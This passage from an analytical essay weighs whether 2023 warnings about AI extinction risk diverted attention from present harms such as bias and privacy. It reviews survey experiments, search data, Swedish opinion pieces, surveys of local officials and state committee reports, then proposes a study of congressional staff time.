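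The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines. The P value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values upward because they were testing 69 hypotheses across the three experiments.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
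|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
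| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines raised concern about existential risk by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are increases and one is a decrease, but only the February increase is clearly distinguishable from zero. These results support the view that alarm helps every cause slightly more than they support the diversion charge.

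The one decrease came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, and the adjusted P value only just missed the usual threshold. Critics could reasonably have cited that result alone as a hint of distraction, but the drop did not recur in the larger June experiment. The June figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as May's, though a small drop remains possible. Hoes and Gilardi say in the text that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction, which is more accurate than the flat denial in the paper's title.

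Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and expected the two to be about equally serious if they happened. A politician who followed public opinion would therefore have had good reason to keep working on present harms.

### Why readers are a poor stand-in for legislators

Participants in the experiments rated each risk separately, so they could give both biased hiring software and runaway AI a 9 out of 10 without choosing between them. In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank the risks, which is closer to a real choice, but the article's main text gives effects only for the ratings. Asking participants to divide ten hours of committee time among the risks would have been an even closer test.

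The extinction headlines also didn't replace anything, since the control group read nothing. Critics in 2023 worried that an article on extinction might run instead of one on wrongful arrests, or that Bengio might testify instead of a civil-rights lawyer.

By February 2024 most participants, including those in the control group, had probably been seeing extinction stories for most of a year, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had already heard the warnings. A Senate aide in 2023, by contrast, might have spent months in meetings on the subject, working next to a fellow who knew it well. That aide could remain as worried about discrimination as before and still spend the week drafting a licensing plan.

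Some people on the safety side have taken the result as settling the matter. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". The post also noted that Hoes had called existential worries "sci-fi doom" when publicizing the paper, so any bias on her part probably ran the other way. This is a fair reason to trust the experiment, but not to apply its result to Congress. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

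A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), interprets the experiments more narrowly, as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals. It leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Experiments using three rounds of headlines could not have detected such a gap, because it concerns what institutions choose to look at.

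There is another reason to doubt that any diversion went through the general public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that communication centered on existential risk has not produced sustained mobilization. They write that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. If that is right, extinction warnings probably reached Congress mainly through scientists, executives and advisers. Results from an online panel of volunteers are weak evidence of how those people influence a senator.

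### Google searches and Twitter followers

In December 2023 a researcher in AI governance published an analysis of what happened to public interest in present harms after the warnings. He disclosed that he was closer to the safety side than the ethics side. He was annoyed with both sides because people had confidently asserted or denied the diversion charge, but almost nobody had looked for evidence.

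His main source was Google search data from January 2022 onward, covering 14 topics. Five were researchers on the ethics side, five were organizations, and four were subjects: algorithmic bias, AI ethics, copyright and lethal autonomous weapons. He compared search interest between ChatGPT's release and the spring 2023 warnings with interest after the warnings. Interest rose for 11 of the 14 topics and fell for autonomous weapons, Emily Bender and the Alan Turing Institute.

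Growing interest in AI as a whole would also produce a rise like that, so he tried to isolate the effect of the warnings with a simple causal model. In the model, general interest in AI affects interest in both existential risk and topics such as copyright, and interest in existential risk can also affect interest in copyright directly. He compared times when general interest in AI was similar but interest in existential risk differed, and attributed the remaining difference in copyright searches to interest in existential risk.

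The table shows eight of his 14 topics. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much searches for a topic normally vary. A rise of 0.3 would move a topic from the middle of its usual range to about the 62nd percentile.

| Search topic | Change after the warnings | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | +1.3 | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
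| AI ethics | +1.0 | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.16 to +0.30 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 |
| AI Now Institute | +0.9 | 0.0 | −0.13 to +0.29 |
| Emily Bender | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 |
| Timnit Gebru | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.04 to +0.37 |

A before-and-after comparison can't settle the diversion charge. For example, searches for copyright rose more than searches for any other topic, but according to the model, they would have risen further if people had been less interested in existential risk.

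For ten of the 14 topics, the interval includes zero, so the model's estimates don't show whether the warnings raised or lowered interest. Of the other four, copyright and AI ethics lost interest, while Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League gained it. The researcher concluded that interest in present harms had not suffered and mentioned only copyright as a possible exception. AI ethics is another by his own figures, although the estimated loss is small.

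It may not be a coincidence that the two critics gained attention while the two subjects lost it. Reporters covering the extinction warnings often wanted a reply, and a reader who saw Bender's name in such an article might look her up without learning much about biased software. That would publicize the critics without necessarily drawing attention to the harms they study.

The model makes the strong assumption that only general interest in AI affects both interest in existential risk and interest in the other topic. A well-publicized Senate hearing that covered both extinction and copyright would violate this assumption. The model also allows interest in existential risk to affect interest in the other topic but not the reverse, although Gebru and her coauthors' reply to the pause letter presumably sent some readers to the letter. As a check, the researcher estimated the effect on searches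 for well-known people on the safety side, which ought to be positive. The estimates were positive for Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others, but slightly negative for Paul Christiano. He conceded that the model was not accurate and that its results were weak evidence.

He also looked at how many Twitter followers ethics researchers had gained since just before ChatGPT's release. Their follower counts grew at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before, and those of Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Bender each jumped suddenly. Follower counts are a poor measure of lost attention, though, because people rarely unfollow someone just because their interests have shifted.

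The rest of his case relied on Biden's executive order and other policy, continued foundation grants to the critics' organizations, and a comparison with environmentalism. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and some environmentalists complain that climate change absorbs all the attention. Yet the share of deaths due to air pollution has fallen over three decades in high- and middle-income countries. He admitted that this could have happened even if climate change had been a distraction, and the same difficulty affects every count of hearings or bills.

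He thought each kind of evidence was weak alone, but that together they gave some reason to believe the warnings had not, so far, reduced attention or resources for present harms. That conclusion seems about right for public interest, but his search and follower data have little bearing on how officials set a committee's schedule.

### Opinion articles in Swedish newspapers

Newspapers are somewhat closer to politics than search engines, since politicians read them and write for them. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched Swedish opinion pages from January 2000 to 25 October 2023. They found 318 articles that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three researchers divided these among themselves and judged whether each article's core argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Short-term risks were concrete, current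 problems, such as police facial recognition that makes racially biased mistakes, and long-term risks were hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence.

The short-term group contained 31 articles, the long-term group 11 and the group without risk 32. These totals cover the whole period, but the number of articles rose sharply from January 2023. Articles on short-term risk increased most, while those on long-term risk increased only modestly. If coverage of extinction risk had been displacing present harms on Sweden's opinion pages, one would expect articles on long-term risk to have increased more than those on short-term risk.

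No politician in the Swedish sample wrote an article mainly about long-term risk, and most of their articles didn't stress risk at all. The paper's figures for politicians are inconsistent, since it counts 14 articles but sorts only 12 by type of risk. Computer scientists also avoided long-term risk, and 13 of their 15 articles were about short-term problems. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on long-term risk.

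One of the 74 articles made the diversion charge in its headline. "Skrämsel om AI döljer de verkliga problemen" (roughly, "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems") appeared in Göteborgs-Posten on 24 February 2023, more than a month before the pause letter became public. Six days earlier, the newspaper had run an article accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Moa Johansson, one of the study's six authors, had co-written the 24 February article. Bruinsma and colleagues disclosed this and had someone else classify the article.

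Sweden is only partly comparable to the United States because it leaves much of its AI regulation to the EU and its politicians took little part in the debate. The 74 articles still show that commentators in one country could discuss extinction risk in 2023 without writing less about present harms.

### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

Only one before-and-after study surveyed officials. Hatz and colleagues received 524 complete responses from elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships in the spring of 2022, and 504 in May and June 2023. The second survey began after the pause letter and was still under way when the Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement.

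In both surveys, officials rated on a five-point scale how AI would affect jobs, surveillance, democracy and other things between 2025 and 2050. In the main analysis, no expectation changed significantly between the two surveys. But many officials had answered "don't know", which the main analysis counted as neutral. When Hatz and colleagues instead treated those answers as missing and estimated them from the officials' other answers, five expectations were significantly more pessimistic in the later survey (marked with an asterisk in the table).

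| What officials expected AI to affect | Change, main analysis | Change, alternative analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | −0.31 | −0.39* |
| Quality of life | −0.27 | −0.39* |
| Size of the US economy | −0.27 | −0.38* |
| Strength of US democracy | −0.28 | −0.34* |
| Amount of misinformation | +0.30 | +0.35* |
| Bias and discrimination | +0.19 | +0.25 |
| Data privacy and security | −0.08 | −0.19 |
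| Level of surveillance | −0.01 | +0.03 |

Strictly speaking, these are changes among Democrats, the group the statistical model uses as its baseline. Republicans' changes were not significantly different.

Worry about present harms didn't fall significantly in either analysis. Worry about jobs and misinformation rose, at least in the alternative analysis, and worry about surveillance stayed about the same. The latter had limited room to rise, because 83% of officials across the two surveys already expected AI to increase surveillance. Support for stricter data-privacy rules and for bias audits of hiring software held steady. General support for regulating AI changed the most, rising from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

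This pattern suggests that the spring of 2023 did not make officials care less about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of extinction advocacy, because neither survey asked about extinction. Hatz and colleagues therefore can't say whether officials who feared it had different priorities from those who didn't. They also surveyed different people each year, so some of the change could reflect who chose to respond. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risk, paid for the surveys, though the questions were mostly about jobs, privacy and fairness.

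The surveys also contained a small experiment on thinking about the distant future. Hatz and colleagues asked about half of the officials, chosen at random, to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might live to 2100. All the officials then judged AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100. The prompt made no significant difference, but the share expecting a negative effect rose from 35% to 55% in the year between the two surveys.

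Another limitation is that the respondents were local officials, such as county commissioners, rather than national legislators. Most (57%) thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and about half felt too poorly informed to make them. AI took up so little of their working time that attention to one AI risk had hardly begun to reduce the time they had for others.

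### What state committees wrote down

State committees on AI had the more direct job of studying the subject and advising legislators. Migineishvili and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had set up such a committee and 18 had published a report. Only Vermont's report, from 2020, is older than ChatGPT. The researchers recorded every risk each report mentioned and compared the results with a large collection of academic writing on AI risk.

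| Risk | Share of state reports | Share of academic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 61% | 70% |
| Worse performance for some groups | 50% | 17% |
| Misinformation | 44% | 46% |
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 59% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm | 13% or 16% | 57% |
| Concentration of power | 16% | 41% |
| Environmental harm | 16% | 38% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

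The paper gives two figures for the share of reports that mentioned cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, 13% in the text and 16% in a table. The true number is probably three reports out of 18, since three would be nearly 17% and two would be 11%. By the same arithmetic, eight reports mentioned misinformation and 11 mentioned discrimination or toxic content.

None of the 18 reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, the central fear behind the extinction statement, though nearly all of the committees wrote after the statement had made headlines worldwide. This suggests that extinction advocacy did not influence these committees, even if it took over government agendas elsewhere in 2023 and 2024.

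The present-harms critics didn't get everything they wanted either. Committees often mentioned bias and misinformation but mostly left out concentrated power and environmental damage. Migineishvili and colleagues also found that the reports discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks and treated its spread as inevitable. Companies had plenty of influence over what committees heard. Of 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. Leach found a similar pattern in the Senate hearings.

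Dhanaraj Thakur, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Center for Democracy and Technology, one of the groups campaigning on present harms. The finding that states gave so little attention to runaway AI therefore doesn't come from people with an interest in clearing the safety groups of the charge.

One weakness of this method for studying diversion is that the researchers included any mention of a risk, so one sentence about discrimination counts as much as a chapter. A committee could have spent most of its meetings on one risk and then listed ten others in its report for completeness. The researchers also didn't interview officials, and they describe the reports as only a proxy for what policymakers think.

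### Which claims these studies can test

The critics made four claims, about officials' attention, the choice of remedies, companies' accountability, and money and talent. The table shows which of these claims each study can help assess.

| Study | Who or what | What the researchers measured | Claims it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people in the US and Britain, 2024 | Ratings of AI's risks after reading headlines | Attention, but only the public's |
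| The search analysis of December 2023 | Google searches and Twitter followers, 2022 to 2023 | Interest in critics, their organizations and four subjects | Attention, but only the public's |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | 74 Swedish opinion articles, 2000 to 2023 | The kind of risk at the center of each article | Attention among commentators |
| Hatz and colleagues | 1,028 responses from local US officials, 2022 and 2023 | Expectations about AI and support for policies | Officials' concerns, and remedies |
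| Migineishvili and colleagues | 18 state committee reports | Risks mentioned and remedies proposed | Officials' written priorities, and remedies |

None of these studies bears on whether companies used talk of the future to escape accountability. Only the December 2023 analysis dealt with money, through the foundation grants. All five measured what people thought, searched for or wrote, not how officials spent their time.

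### A study of legislators' time

The most useful study would follow the same congressional offices for several years. Staff would record their weekly hours on each AI issue: discrimination, surveillance, privacy, jobs, frontier models and China. Researchers would also need a record of their other work, because only hours taken from present harms would support the diversion charge. Hatz and colleagues recommend long-term studies of policymakers, but to track their attitudes and competence rather than how they spend their time.

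Such a study would still have to separate the effect of advocacy from the interests an office already had. A fellowship program could help by choosing offices by lottery when more of them want a technical fellow than it can supply. If the offices that won a fellow from a safety-funded program then spent fewer hours on present harms than those that lost, the fellow would be the likely reason. If they spent more hours on both present harms and extinction risk, the critics would have to give up that part of their case. Horizon would have to agree to the lottery, and offices would have to accept whichever fellow they drew, but neither has much reason to do so.

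A cheaper version would adapt the Zurich experiments for congressional staff. Researchers could brief aides on extinction risk, discrimination or an unrelated subject, with each aide getting one briefing, and then ask them to plan a fixed number of hearings or divide a fixed number of staff hours. Giving more to one issue would leave less for others, as it does at work. But aides wouldn't have to carry out a plan made for a researcher, and their bosses might overrule a real one, so the experiment would measure aides' priorities better than their behavior.

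It is too late to ask congressional aides to keep diaries for 2023. Old calendars, drafts of hearing notices and lists of meetings may still exist, but the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress, so researchers would have to ask each office for them. Interviews would be easier to arrange but less reliable, since former aides may not remember which meeting replaced which, and most of them will by now have heard the charge that extinction risk distracted them.
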